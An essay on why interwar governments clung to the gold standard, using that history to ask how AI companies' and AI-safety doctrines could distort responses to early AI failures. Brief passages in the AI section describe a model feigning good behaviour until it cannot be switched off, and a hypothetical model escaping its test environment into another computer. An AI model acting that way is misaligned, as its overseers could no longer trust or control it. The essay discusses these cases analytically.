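# The Interwar Gold Standard and How Doctrine Could Distort Responses to Early AI Failures

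## The gold standard doctrine and its counterparts in AI

The gold standard was a monetary system in which currencies could be exchanged for gold at a fixed price. Most large trading economies used it before 1914, dropped it during the First World War and rebuilt it in the 1920s, with Britain returning in 1925. The Great Depression followed, and by the end of 1936 the rebuilt system was gone. In *Still Fettered After All These Years*, Eichengreen (2002) described a near-consensus among economic historians that policy mistakes and the international monetary system spread the slump, that banking crises and the collapse of the gold standard deepened it, and that recovery came when countries abandoned gold.

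Governments and central banks at the time mostly believed the opposite, and they kept defending the system as the damage grew. Doctrine may be part of the explanation. A doctrine is a shared set of beliefs about how a system works and what must be done, and it determines in advance how the people who hold it interpret new evidence. Eichengreen and Temin (2000), in *The Gold Standard and the Great Depression*, argued that such an outlook strongly influenced interwar leaders, who reinforced it in how they talked to one another. Interests and hard constraints also kept countries on gold, and historians still disagree about how much each factor mattered.

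Like the interwar central bankers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, and the researchers and campaigners who worry about those models, hold firm beliefs about where danger will come from and what to do about it. The companies' systems have started to fail in unexpected ways. If doctrine kept central bankers from learning, these beliefs could be having a similar effect in AI, though that depends on how the older doctrine worked and how wrong it turned out to be.

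### How the system worked

Each member country set an official price for gold, called the parity, in its own currency. Any two countries' parities fixed the exchange rate between their currencies. An ounce of gold cost $20.67 in New York and about £4.25 in London, so a pound was worth about $4.86, the rate at which Britain returned to gold in 1925. If the market rate moved far from that figure, traders could profit by exchanging the weaker currency for gold and shipping it across the Atlantic, and their trades pushed the rate back toward it.

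Suppose Britain buys more abroad than it sells. Foreigners accumulate pounds they do not want and exchange them for gold at the Bank of England. The Bank's reserve falls, and to stop the loss it must raise Bank rate, the interest rate it sets and its main tool for defending the pound's fixed value in gold. Within days, the higher rate attracts foreign investors seeking a better return. Over the following months, it also makes borrowing more expensive at home. Firms order less, shops reduce their prices, and employers cut wages or lay people off. Once British prices and wages have fallen far enough, British goods become cheaper abroad, exports rise and the gold returns. The economy adjusts through prices, wages and employment while the exchange rate stays fixed.

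In theory, a country receiving gold issued more money against it and let its prices rise, and so took on part of the adjustment. Bernanke and James (1991), in *The Gold Standard, Deflation, and Financial Crisis in the Great Depression*, pointed out that nothing compelled it to do so. A central bank that kept losing gold would eventually run out, but one that kept gaining it could "sterilize" the inflow indefinitely, keeping the gold from adding to the money in circulation. The system therefore tended towards deflation, a general fall in prices, which raises the real burden of debts and wages fixed in money.

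The same bias existed before 1914 but did less harm. Bernanke and James attribute this largely to the Bank of England, a profit-making institution at the centre of the prewar system. Gold in a vault earns no interest, so the Bank had reason to hold little of it. The central banks of France and the United States, which accumulated most of the gold after the war, had little or no such incentive.

Post-war reserve laws made matters worse by requiring most central banks to hold gold worth a fixed fraction of their liabilities, often close to 40%. At that ratio, each unit of gold supports 2.5 units of money, so a bank at its limit that loses gold worth 1 million has to withdraw 2.5 million from circulation. The laws also kept central banks from using most of their gold. Bernanke and James quote League of Nations figures showing that 41 countries held $9,378 million in gold in 1929, of which only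 $2,178 million was above the legal minimum. Even that surplus was not fully usable, because investors became alarmed well before a reserve reached its minimum.

Many central banks also held part of their reserves in pounds and dollars, which were only partly backed by gold. When devaluation began to look likely, they sold those holdings, and every bank that shifted into gold added to the pressure on the others. As Irwin (2014) explains in *Who Anticipated the Great Depression?*, the price of gold in money is fixed, so if central banks all want more gold at once, gold can become more valuable only if everything else gets cheaper.

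### What its defenders believed

According to Irwin, the politicians and central bankers who ran this system viewed the parity as an inviolable contract, to be defended even if that meant high unemployment. They had a serious argument. Countries had long suspended gold in wartime (their governments or central banks stopped exchanging currency for gold) and returned to the old parity afterwards. A government with that reputation could borrow more cheaply in the next war, because lenders expected repayment in money of roughly the value they had lent. A government that devalued would have lost that reputation.

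By 1925 the promise hardly seemed to need defending in Britain. On 28 April Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Treasury, announced the return to gold to Parliament, calling it the country's "settled and declared policy" (Hansard, 1925). He said he was ready to argue the currency controversies, but not that day.

The same view held that deflation was a necessary correction. A boom had pushed prices, wages and debts too high, and they had to fall before sound business could resume. Cheap money would only delay the correction. After 1929, this belief led people to see deflation, the main symptom of the slump, as a sign that the economy was recovering. Irwin notes that it also gave officials an excuse for doing very little.

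Defenders of the gold standard also believed that leaving it would bring inflation and ruin. British officials had reasoned since 1918 that without the discipline of gold, credit would keep expanding and prices rising until nobody trusted the currency. Hyperinflation in several central European countries after the war and the French franc's repeated crises between 1922 and 1926 seemed to support this view.

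The gold standard's defenders had sensible reasons to trust it. The pre-war version had run for more than thirty years without a major crisis of convertibility, and people credited it with much of the prosperity of the late nineteenth century. But its defenders underestimated how much the rebuilt version differed from the one they remembered.

### From the return to the last exits

Britain's return to gold prompted many other countries to follow. By the end of 1925, 28 of the 48 currencies on a League of Nations list were pegged to gold. By the end of 1928, apart from China and a few small countries on silver, Bernanke and James count only Spain, Portugal, Rumania and Japan as off gold. The system began to break down less than three years later. The exit dates below come from Bernanke and James's chronology.

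| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| April 1925 | Britain announces its return at the pre-war parity |
| June 1928 | France makes its return official, at a parity that undervalues the franc |
| 1928–1929 | The United States tightens credit; its output peaks in August 1929 and its stock market crashes in October |
| September 1931 | Britain suspends; Denmark, Norway and Sweden leave in the same month |
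| March–April 1933 | The United States suspends, then devalues |
| March 1935 | Belgium devalues |
| October 1936 | France devalues, and so does the Netherlands |

The British decision had prominent critics from the start. John Maynard Keynes warned that the old parity could seriously damage export industries such as coal, according to UK Parliament's *Churchill's speech about the Gold Standard*. Six years later, Britain left the gold standard during a financial crisis, without having planned to. The countries that stayed on gold after Britain and the United States left, led by France, became known as the gold bloc.

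### What deflation does to a debt

Falling prices were so destructive because they made existing debts harder to repay. A farmer who owes 100 and sells wheat at 1 a sack can clear the debt with 100 sacks. If prices fall by 25%, a sack brings in only 0.75, but the debt is still 100 because the contract fixes it in money. The farmer now needs 100 ÷ 0.75, or about 133 sacks, which is a third more wheat for the same loan.

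The real burden of a fixed debt grows faster than prices fall. A 10% fall in prices raises it by 11%, and a 50% fall doubles it. British wholesale prices fell by about 30% over 1930 and 1931, going by the yearly changes in Bernanke and James, so the burden of a fixed debt, measured in wholesale goods, rose by about 42%. In France, which stayed on gold, wholesale prices fell by about 46% between 1929 and 1935, so the burden of a debt taken on in 1929 and still unpaid in 1935 nearly doubled.

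Wages fixed in money work the same way from the employer's side. If the selling price drops by a quarter and the wage does not change, each hour of work costs the firm a third more of its output, and the firm lays people off. Deflation also discourages new borrowing. Cash gains value when prices fall, so nobody will lend for a lower return than they would get by holding cash. If people expect prices to fall by 10% a year, the real interest rate on a loan will be at least about 10%.

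Bernanke and James were most interested in what happened to the banks. A bank owes its depositors fixed sums, and its borrowers owe it fixed sums too, so deflation does it little harm at first. But when borrowers start to default, the bank is left with assets that have lost value, and worried depositors can start a run that causes it to fail. Among the 24 countries they studied, those where deflation led to banking panics had significantly worse depressions than those whose banks remained stable. The gold standard explains why prices fell nearly everywhere, and the state of the banks partly explains why the fall hurt some countries so much more than others.

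### Countries that left gold and countries that stayed

Governments left the gold standard at different times, so the 1930s came close to being a test of the doctrine, which held that leaving would bring inflation and ruin. Britain did not suspend convertibility in 1931 to test this prediction, but afterwards anyone could compare the countries that had left with those that had stayed. One can call such an episode an unintended experiment, meaning a policy change made for other reasons whose results test a doctrine's prediction.

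The classic comparison is by Eichengreen and Sachs (1984), in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*, a working paper that appeared as a journal article the following year. They took ten European countries and set two numbers side by side: how much of its 1929 gold value each currency still had in 1935, and how industrial production in 1935 compared with 1929. The line that best fits the ten points is

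production in 1935 = 153.9 − 0.69 × (gold value of the currency in 1935),

with both quantities at 100 in 1929. A country that had kept its parity, such as France, sits at 100 on the currency scale, and the line puts its output at about 85% of the 1929 level. The pound had fallen to 59, which gives about 113%. The relationship is statistically significant at the 99% level and accounts for a little over half of the variation between countries. Germany and Belgium fit it badly. Germany had kept its official parity behind exchange controls that did much of the work of a devaluation, and Belgium had devalued only in 1935, too late for much to show.

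Ten points is a small sample, and the causation could run the other way, with recovering countries choosing to devalue. Eichengreen and Sachs answered that in annual data the devaluation came before the recovery in every case. They added that the faster-growing countries were gaining gold, so growth is unlikely to have driven them off the gold standard. Their third argument, probably the strongest, is that a government's commitment to gold in the 1930s depended heavily on its experience in the 1920s, with countries that had been through a bad inflation holding on longest. The date of exit was therefore partly a historical accident, which makes the comparison about as close to an experiment as the period allows.

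Bernanke and James widened the comparison to 24 countries. From 1932 to 1935, industrial production grew about seven percentage points a year faster in countries off gold than in countries on it. The countries that left in 1931 had been doing slightly worse than the later gold bloc in 1930 and 1931, so they had not simply started out stronger. Britain and France show the contrast. British industrial output was flat in 1932, then grew by about 5%, 12% and 7% in the next three years. French output fell by about 17% in 1932, recovered by 13% in 1933, and fell again in 1934 and 1935.

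The same figures show nothing like the hyperinflations that officials had in mind when they predicted inflation. In countries off gold, wholesale prices on average fell by 1% in 1932, did not change in 1933, and rose by 3% in 1934 and 4% in 1935. Greece had the sharpest rise, about 20% in 1932. In countries still on gold, prices kept falling every year.

In 1932 the money supply grew at much the same rate in countries on and off gold, which fits poorly with the usual explanation that leaving gold freed central banks to expand it. Bernanke and James concede that this part of the case is "a bit less clear-cut". In 1933 output rose a little faster in the countries on gold. Eichengreen argues in *Golden Fetters* that recovery was possible only after abandoning the gold standard. That seems right for a lasting recovery but slightly too strong for a single good year, since output in France, the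 Netherlands and Poland grew by about 10% in 1933 before stalling.

Defenders of gold had a stronger argument when they warned that devaluation could harm other countries. Devaluing makes a country's goods cheaper relative to everyone else's, so its recovery may weaken theirs. Eichengreen and Sachs (1985) found that devaluing countries did harm others by drawing in gold, which left less for the rest. But they also showed that if all countries had devalued together and issued more money against their revalued gold, interest rates would have fallen everywhere and no country would have lost trade to another. They criticized the way countries in the 1930s devalued one at a time, usually in a crisis, because each exit raised doubts about the next weakest currency.

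### How much of the deflation came from France

The world was not short of gold, since reserves grew by 19% between 1928 and 1933, but France came to hold a much larger share. *Did France Cause the Great Depression?* (Irwin, 2010) reports that this share rose from 7% in 1926 to 27% in 1932, when France held nearly as much gold as the United States with an economy about a quarter of the size. French law required the Bank of France to hold gold worth 35% of its liabilities, but by 1932 it held nearly 80%.

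To estimate what this did to prices, Irwin first measured how the world's gold stock and world prices had moved together between 1875 and 1924. On average, a 10% increase in the gold stock was followed a year later by prices about 15% higher. If that relationship had continued, prices would have risen by about 15% between 1928 and 1933, after allowing for normal growth in demand for gold, but they fell by 42% between 1928 and 1932.

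Irwin then calculated how much gold France and the United States held beyond what they would have needed at their 1928 reserve ratios. The excess came to 6% of the world's gold stock in 1929 and 12% in each of the next three years. The two countries contributed equally in 1929 and 1930, and France accounted for almost all of the excess in 1931 and 1932. By his estimate, withdrawing that much gold from use directly explains half of the worldwide deflation of 1930 and 1931, and indirectly explains some of the rest.

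"Half" is a rough figure. Gold and prices are only loosely linked from year to year (in the decades before 1914, the gold stock explains just 17% of the yearly variation in prices), and the 15% response has a wide margin of error. The direction is harder to dispute, because the Bank of France's gold grew by 159% between the end of 1928 and the end of 1932 while the French money supply grew by 1%.

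French officials rejected the charge. They told the British that gold was coming in because investors trusted French policy, and that Britain could stop losing it by raising interest rates. Their defence had some merit. The Bank of France had issued new francs against the gold, much as the rules of the system required, but a weak banking system then absorbed most of the expansion. The law of 1928, written to prevent another inflation, also barred the Bank from buying government securities, the most obvious remedy. But Irwin also reports that in January 1931, with gold at 55% of its liabilities, the Bank considered and rejected a proposal to suspend its gold purchases. French policymakers were content with the situation. A country could follow the doctrine and prosper for a time by its own measures while deepening the slump in neighbouring countries.

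### Beliefs about AI that could play the same part

AI companies, meaning the developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also act on beliefs about a system that nobody fully understands. So does the AI safety community, which consists of the researchers, forums, institutes and campaigners who work mainly on severe risks from advanced AI. None of these beliefs has the standing that gold had in 1925, and several conflict with each other. Five of them could play the role of doctrine.

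OpenAI has long argued that the safest way to learn is to release models and repair them, a practice it calls iterative deployment. It reasons that no laboratory test can anticipate what millions of users will try, so a company finds the real faults only after release, and it is better to find them while models are still fairly weak and mistakes do little harm. Gradual release also gives schools, courts and governments time to adjust. A company that worked in secret and then released one enormously capable system would have to deal with all of its faults at once, and the public would have no experience with anything like it.

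Anthropic's founding argument is that a careful company must stay at the frontier, because some dangerous behaviour appears only in the most capable models and the people studying it need access to them, and because a company without such models has little influence on industry practice or legislation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also argued that a general halt would not hold, because the recipe for powerful AI is too simple and its military and economic value too great. If companies in democracies stopped, he argues, authoritarian states would carry on. If he is right, a careful company that drops out leaves the race to less careful developers without stopping it.

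All three companies have also emphasized capability thresholds set in advance. Each sets these out in a safety framework, a published policy stating which model capabilities or risks trigger which precautions. Anthropic published its first in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. A typical threshold is whether a model could substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The companies argue, reasonably, that people choose precautions better before a valuable product is waiting for approval. Capabilities are also easier to test than intentions, and strict safeguards are expensive, so it makes sense to introduce them as the danger grows.

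Parts of the AI safety community are much gloomier, and believe that decisive evidence of misalignment will come late or in one expected form. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the main argument in 2014. He argued that a system with the wrong aims that is clever enough to understand its situation has good reason to behave well while people can still switch it off, so its good behaviour proves little and it behaves badly only once it is too late to respond. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, has argued a strong version of this for years. Others expect a warning shot, an early, survivable AI failure that could prompt stronger precautions before a worse one. But they tend to picture a particular kind, such as a model caught plotting against its developers, because deliberate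 deception would be much harder to dismiss as an ordinary bug.

The last candidate comes from critics of both groups. In 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is a normal technology that spreads slowly. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting those products adopted by hospitals, factories and offices, which have to change how they work before they gain much. Electricity, for example, took decades to transform factories. Regulation and caution slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, the slow spread leaves time to deal with harms by familiar means such as audits, liability and better security.

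People who hold these doctrines might interpret the same AI incident differently. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or behaves in a way its developer did not intend and that could have caused harm. Suppose a model under test escapes its test environment and gets into a stranger's computer, with no serious consequences. Someone who believes in release and repair would see a fault to fix, found with little harm done. Someone who believes in staying at the frontier would see another reason for careful people to be the ones building such models. A threshold policy may not apply if the model crossed no threshold. Someone watching for a scheming machine may see clumsiness and keep waiting, and someone who thinks AI is a normal technology will probably see a lapse in computer security. Any of these readings could be correct, but the worry is that people can settle on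 one before anyone has investigated what happened.

A doctrine can be true, and much of what the defenders of gold believed was true. Governments without a monetary anchor had ruined their currencies within living memory, and a reputation for keeping promises did lower the cost of borrowing. But the defenders were wrong to think that deflation would cure itself and that leaving the gold standard would be worse than staying on it, and they had arranged their beliefs so that several years of falling prices did not count as evidence against either claim. Each of the AI beliefs can be checked for the same problem by asking what, short of catastrophe, would lead the people who hold it to give it up.

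## Whether doctrine, interest or constraint kept countries on gold

The comparison with AI holds only if beliefs changed what governments did. Countries may instead have stayed on gold because powerful people profited from it, or because governments could not have left. In either case, governments would have decided much the same without the doctrine, and an AI company hoping to avoid their mistake would learn more from the central bankers' incomes and debts than from their opinions.

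### A shared mentality

Eichengreen and Temin make the boldest claim for ideas, explaining leaders' attachment to gold by a shared mentality that put the parity first. In *Doctrinal Determinants, Domestic and International, of Federal Reserve Policy 1914-1933*, Eichengreen (2014) later added to this mentality the idea that gold beyond the legal minimum was worth holding because it increased confidence. When a country ran into trouble, most of the adjustment fell on people outside the central bank. An official with these priorities has little reason to compare unemployment on gold with unemployment off it, because he does not consider leaving an option.

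The thesis is also about how leaders reinforced the mentality in conversation. *Shocking intellectual austerity* (Morrison, 2016) describes one such conversation, a telephone call in August 1931. Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, had collapsed from strain and was recovering in Canada. George Harrison called him from New York, where he ran the most important of the twelve regional banks of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Harrison described the budget cuts being discussed in London, which were about to bring down the government, and Norman thought they were not severe enough. They were discussing how much deflation Britain needed when about a fifth of its workforce was already unemployed.

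Talk alone is weak evidence, though, because people also praise a policy to one another when they profit from it or see no way out of it. Showing that the mentality had an effect requires cases where interests or constraints favored a different policy.

### Who gained from gold

Deflation raised the real value of debts, so people who lived on bonds or loan repayments gained as long as borrowers could pay. The banks and trading houses of the City of London also depended on foreigners' trust in the pound. Exporters, farmers with mortgages and workers at risk of losing their jobs had opposing interests. The political scientist Jeffry Frieden has argued that countries went on or off gold amid bitter fights between groups like these. Morrison, who quotes him, agrees that the winners were well placed to influence policy, since traders and financiers had close ties to British policymakers and were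 often policymakers themselves.

He replies that interests can explain a choice only if people know which option serves them. A steelmaker can easily see how a tariff on foreign steel would affect its sales. The effect of a floating pound on the same firm depends on import prices, interest rates, wages and how other governments respond, so the steelmaker has to rely on somebody's theory. In 1931 the accepted theory was that leaving gold would bring financial chaos and more unemployment, so many people who stood to gain from leaving never asked for it. In the six weeks before Britain left, Morrison finds only one member of Parliament, Edward Wise, openly calling for devaluation. Half of the Labour cabinet voted against the bankers' cuts to unemployment insurance, but none of them proposed devaluation instead. The Trades Union Congress came closest, saying that devaluation would in theory be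 the most effective step Britain could take alone, though it preferred a joint expansion by several countries.

Ramsay MacDonald, the Labour prime minister, is Morrison's best example. An official committee had recommended nearly £100 million of spending cuts, including £67 million from support for the unemployed. MacDonald's cabinet would agree to only £56 million, including £22 million from that support, and the Bank of England rejected this as too little. MacDonald admitted that the bankers' demands negated everything his party stood for. He accepted that the unions spoke for most workers, but thought they had misunderstood the crisis: "They do not know & their minds are rigid." On 24 August he formed a government with the Conservatives to carry out the cuts, calling it "political suicide". Most of his party went into opposition.

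The interests of MacDonald's voters or party do not easily explain his defence of the parity. His case is imperfect evidence, though, because he stayed on as prime minister until 1935, so the political damage fell more on Labour than on him. The dissenting ministers seem to be better evidence. They had already broken with the bankers and gained nothing by protecting the parity, yet they did not suggest giving it up.

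The evidence is against the crude version of the interest explanation, in which bankers gave the Bank of England its orders. By custom the big commercial banks had no seats on its board, and merchant bankers held fewer than a third. Ernest Harvey, the deputy governor who ran the Bank while Norman was ill, was a vicar's son who had started there as a clerk and had almost no ties to the City. But interest could still have played an indirect part, because the theory everyone had absorbed suited creditors, who had the money and standing to keep it respectable. Morrison shows that people acted on a mistaken theory, which doesn't settle why they held that theory.

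### When governments had no choice

A government can know that a policy is harmful and still be unable to change it. Suppose a country with little gold lowers interest rates to help its unemployed. Investors suspect that a devaluation is coming and move their money abroad before it happens. The country loses gold, and within weeks the central bank has to raise rates again. A government that relies on foreign loans has even less freedom to change policy, since its lenders can refuse the next loan.

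The economic historian Knut Borchardt made the best-known argument of this kind in 1979. He argued that Heinrich Brüning, the German chancellor who cut spending and wages between 1930 and 1932 as unemployment climbed, had almost no alternative. Nobody at home or abroad would finance a larger deficit, and Germany's reparations agreements tied the mark to gold and limited what the central bank could lend the state. After the hyperinflation of 1923, hardly anyone in German politics would have backed printing money anyway.

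Other historians have disputed how tight these limits were, and Germany's next steps are hard to explain with Borchardt's argument. In the summer of 1931 it introduced exchange controls, which restricted moving money out of the country and so removed much of the danger of capital flight. The government still held the mark at its old gold value, and in December Brüning decreed another round of wage and price cuts. Capital flight no longer explains much of this. Foreign-currency debts, which a devaluation would have increased in marks, explain part of it, as does Brüning's hope of getting reparations cancelled.

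British ministers faced a similar limit in August 1931. Philip Snowden, who ran the Treasury, passed MacDonald a warning that foreigners thought the British budget unsound. Whatever the foundation for that belief, Snowden wrote, "there can be no doubt about its reality". The Bank announced £80 million of new foreign credits on 28 August, four days after MacDonald formed the new government, which supports Snowden's view. Lenders' beliefs about sound policy limited what Britain could do, whether or not British ministers shared them. A doctrine held by a country's creditors constrains that country, so ideas and constraints overlap more than the debate between historians might suggest.

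How tight the constraint was also depended on how much gold a country had. In *Was Expansionary Monetary Policy Feasible During the Great Contraction?*, Bordo, Choudhri and Schwartz (2002) simulated large bond purchases by the Federal Reserve, which would have put more money into circulation, in two periods of the slump, October 1930 to February 1931 and September 1931 to January 1932. In both simulations the purchases averted the banking panics without endangering the dollar's link to gold. Bordo, Choudhri and Schwartz accept that gold constrained small open economies with limited reserves, but argue that the United States, with its massive reserves, was free to act. Their result depends on the accuracy of their model, but the Federal Reserve also tried something similar in practice.

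### The bond purchases of 1932

American officials had felt short of gold at the start of 1932. The law required gold worth at least 40% of the Federal Reserve's banknotes. Commercial bills, which are short-term IOUs from ordinary trade, could back the rest, but any shortage of bills had to be made up with more gold. For $100 of notes, the Federal Reserve might hold $40 of gold and $60 of bills, but if it had only $25 of bills, it needed $75 of gold. As trade shrank, the supply of bills shrank too. Eichengreen reports that Ogden Mills, the Treasury secretary, warned President Hoover that the Federal Reserve might have to contemplate leaving gold.

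Congress solved the problem on 27 February with a single statute that let government bonds take the place of the missing bills. The constraint it removed was itself a doctrine that an earlier Congress had written into law. This was the real bills doctrine, the theory that a central bank should supply only as much credit as genuine trade needs.

That spring the Federal Reserve began buying bonds, eventually about $1 billion worth. Bordo and Sinha (2016), in *A Lesson from the Great Depression that the Fed Might have Learned*, date the purchases from April to August and attribute them to pressure from Congress. Hsieh and Romer (2006), in *Was the Federal Reserve Constrained by the Gold Standard*, used the purchases to test whether gold prevented the United States from expanding its money supply. If it did, an expansion this large should have made investors expect a devaluation.

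Such expectations leave traces in forward exchange rates, which are prices that traders agree today for currency they will hand over later. Suppose traders think there is a 10% chance that the dollar will lose 20% of its value within three months. The expected loss on a dollar is then

0.10 × 20% = 2%,

so dollars for delivery in three months should cost about 2% less than dollars today, measured in a currency that traders trust to stay on gold. American interest rates should also rise relative to rates in that currency, by about 2% over the three months, because lenders want compensation for the same expected loss.

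Hsieh and Romer found "virtually no evidence" in either measure that investors expected a devaluation. The financial press and the Federal Reserve's own records also contained few signs of it. The records matter as much as the prices because officials who wrongly feared a run on the dollar might have stopped buying bonds even though investors were calm. Federal Reserve officials left little trace of any such fear.

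Hsieh and Romer (2001), in the working-paper version of *Was the Federal Reserve Fettered?*, blamed the end of the Federal Reserve's large bond purchases on "a flawed model of the effects of monetary policy" and conflict among the twelve regional banks. Harrison, for example, took low interest rates as a sign that money was already plentiful, according to Eichengreen. Epstein and Ferguson (1984), in *Monetary Policy, Loan Liquidation, and Industrial Conflict*, pointed instead to banks' interests, arguing that the Federal Reserve stopped to protect bank profits. Large bond purchases push down the return on bonds, which hurts banks that have cut back their lending and hold bonds instead.

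The exchange-rate evidence cannot settle that dispute, because a mistaken theory and a concern for bank profits would both have ended the purchases without alarming investors. It is evidence against constraint, but only for the United States in 1932. After Britain left gold in autumn 1931, the United States lost a lot of gold and the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in the middle of a depression. Gold may well have been a tighter limit then, despite what the simulations suggest.

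### Two halves of Mississippi

Isolating the effect of ideas would require two central banks with the same powers and the same problem but different beliefs. Richardson and Troost (2009), in *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression*, found something close to this in Mississippi. The founders of the Federal Reserve had divided the state between two districts, putting the southern half under the regional bank in Atlanta and the northern half under the one in St. Louis.

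The Atlanta Fed followed Bagehot's rule that in a panic a central bank should lend freely to banks that are sound but short of cash. It had done so in four panics before the Depression. Carlson, Mitchener and Richardson recount in *Arresting Banking Panics* how it stopped one of these in 1929 by rushing currency to Florida, where a fruit fly infestation had ruined citrus growers and depositors had begun to empty the local banks.

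The St. Louis Fed held to the real bills doctrine, so it expected to lend less in a slump, when there was less trade to finance. It sometimes refused to lend on bills that met the legal standard. When it did lend, it required government bonds of equal value on top of the bills, so a bank had to hand over $2 of its best assets to get $1 in cash.

The test began on 7 November 1930, when Caldwell and Company, a large financial group in Tennessee, collapsed and started a wave of bank runs across the region. Over the next three weeks, the Atlanta Fed's loans to its member banks rose by $2.8 million, while the St. Louis Fed's fell by $2.1 million. The panic reached Mississippi on 19 December, when the state closed three banks, and within days 49 had shut. Most small banks in the state did not belong to the Federal Reserve and borrowed from larger banks that did, so the Federal Reserve's lending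 affected them indirectly.

Richardson and Troost counted the banks in each half that suspended business, whether for a few days or for good:

| July to June | Atlanta's half | St. Louis's half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1929–1930 | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| 1930–1931 | 14.2% | 39.5% |
| 1931–1932 | 14.9% | 11.8% |
| 1932–1933 | 7.5% | 7.9% |

In the year of the panic, banks in the northern half, under St. Louis, suspended at nearly three times the rate of banks in the southern half, under Atlanta. The northern banks had done slightly better the year before, so they were probably not weaker to begin with. St. Louis relaxed its lending rules in July 1931, and the two halves had similar rates from then on. The gap during the panic is far too large to be chance, and it also appears among banks within 50 miles of the border, where farms, towns and state regulation were much alike. If the 167 banks in the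 northern half in July 1930 had suspended at the southern rate, roughly 42 fewer would have closed that year.

Neither gold nor the law can easily explain the difference, since both regional banks worked under the same gold standard and Federal Reserve Act. A shortage of funds at St. Louis probably doesn't explain it either, since the bank eased its rules seven months later, in a deeper slump. Interest is harder to rule out completely. Richardson and Troost trace the St. Louis doctrine to the city's role as a hub for farm trade, where credit had always risen and fallen with the harvest, so local business did shape the belief. But St. Louis did not adopt the doctrine in response to events in Mississippi, and it is hard to see who in St. Louis gained from the closures there.

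The Mississippi result also complicates Eichengreen and Temin's thesis, although it tests a doctrine about lending and does not directly show why countries stayed on gold. Atlanta's officials were under the same gold standard as the rest of the country, yet they fought bank failures vigorously. In a later paper, Eichengreen describes several competing doctrines inside the Federal Reserve and stresses that each needed advocates who could persuade their colleagues. "The gold standard mentality" is therefore too broad to explain American policy, though it seems about right for the British cabinet in August 1931.

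Constraint can be separated fairly well from doctrine and interest. It was weak in the United States in 1932 and strong in Germany before exchange controls, and the pressure on Britain came partly from other people's doctrine. Doctrine and interest are much harder to separate from each other, because people tend to believe theories that suit their interests. Mississippi is the clearest evidence that a belief can do great damage when powers and circumstances are otherwise similar, but nobody has an equally clean test of the decision to stay on gold.

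### Belief and revenue in AI companies

At an AI company the three explanations usually predict the same behaviour. Suppose testers find something troubling in a new model and the company releases it on schedule anyway. The release brings in revenue (interest), a rival might release first if the company waited (constraint), and the company's staff may sincerely believe that releasing a model and repairing it is the safest way to learn (doctrine). An outsider can't tell from the release alone which of these mattered.

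The cause matters because each one calls for a different remedy. Fines and liability can change a decision that a company made for money. They do much less to prevent an honest mistake, because people who think they are already acting safely don't expect to pay. If rivalry forced the decision, the remedy is probably an agreement that binds the rivals too.

The most useful evidence is how a company responds to a precaution that costs almost nothing but is unnecessary under its doctrine. Keeping fuller records of what models do during internal tests might be one, since it need not delay a product or help a competitor. Suppose an employee proposes it and managers refuse because the model is below the capability threshold at which they expect danger. Concern for revenue hardly explains that refusal, so if the missing records later prove important, the error was doctrinal. If the company instead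 accepts every cheap precaution and finds a safety argument against every expensive one, the error is more likely commercial. The reason for the refusal has to be on record, because companies also skip cheap precautions through neglect.

The Mississippi study suggests a second test, which is to compare companies with similar revenue and rivals but different beliefs. If both have the same kind of failure and each responds as its doctrine would predict, belief is probably having an effect. Another comparison is with people who have no model to sell, such as academics and campaigners in the AI safety community. If they misread an incident in the same way as a company's staff, the company's revenue is unlikely to be the reason, although they have their own interests in funding and reputation.

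Companies also say that slowing down alone would be pointless because customers and investors would move to a competitor. This claim about constraint can be checked much as Hsieh and Romer checked the one about gold. When a company delays or withdraws a model for any reason, researchers can measure how many customers leave and how its valuation changes. If most customers stay, the company had more freedom than it thought, and its belief in the constraint was part of the doctrine.

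Private documents would help distinguish a commercial error from a doctrinal one, as MacDonald's diary and the Federal Reserve's records have helped historians. If the error was commercial, one would expect them to show managers overriding staff who understood the danger in order to meet a launch date. If it was doctrinal, staff and managers would give the same reasons in internal memos as in public. But a sincere belief can still be a product of interest. A company that makes money by releasing models will tend to hire and promote people who think that releasing them is safe, and after a few years everyone there may believe it. In that case, the history of the belief is a better guide. Atlanta's lending doctrine is good evidence because the bank had acted on it in four earlier panics. An AI company's belief deserves similar credit if the company held it before it had anything to sell and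 has since given up significant revenue to follow it.

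## Fear of what would happen if the policy were abandoned

People who defend a policy often predict disaster if anyone abandons it. When enough people believe the prediction, nobody tries the alternative, so nobody learns whether the prediction was right. Eventually people stop discussing the alternative because proposing it sounds reckless. Some predictions of disaster are correct, and nobody should test those by abandoning the policy. It therefore helps to ask whether anyone has tested the prediction, whether someone could test part of it with little risk, and who is harmed if it is wrong.

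### What British ministers predicted in 1931

In August 1931, while the cabinet argued over spending cuts, Snowden told his colleagues that leaving gold would reduce workers' standard of living by 50%. According to Morrison, he also said that if the pound went, the whole international financial structure would collapse, and the ruin would be incomparably worse than the existing depression. MacDonald warned that unemployment would rise rapidly.

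In predicting that living standards would halve, Snowden was in effect predicting that the currency would collapse, since a devaluation alone would hardly have that effect. Suppose a quarter of a worker's spending went on imports, and wages and home prices stayed the same. If the pound lost 30% of its value, imports would cost about 43% more and the cost of living would rise by about 11%. For living standards to halve, the cost of living would have to double, so import prices would have to rise fivefold (0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2). The pound would have to lose 80% of its value for that to happen.

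According to orthodox theory, a cheaper pound would help exporters at first, but more expensive imports would push up wages and then other prices, until British goods were no cheaper abroad than before. To keep the advantage, Britain would have to keep devaluing, which would end in hyperinflation. MacDonald expressed this fear in Parliament in September, while defending the budget that his new government had designed to satisfy the bankers. He said that Britain could not devalue just a little, and had to choose between a stable pound and one that "tumbled without control". He denied that he was scaremongering: "I am giving you some history. That happened in Berlin."

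Almost any budget looked acceptable compared with a collapse of the currency. Three hundred members voted for the cuts. Neville Chamberlain, a leading Conservative, said everybody admitted that the cuts would immediately increase unemployment, but he called them necessary to avert national ruin.

### How devaluation dropped out of the debate

By Morrison's count, only six members of Parliament explicitly discussed devaluation in the six weeks before Britain left gold. Only Edward Wise openly advocated it. Josiah Wedgwood gave it lukewarm support, and the other four warned of its dangers.

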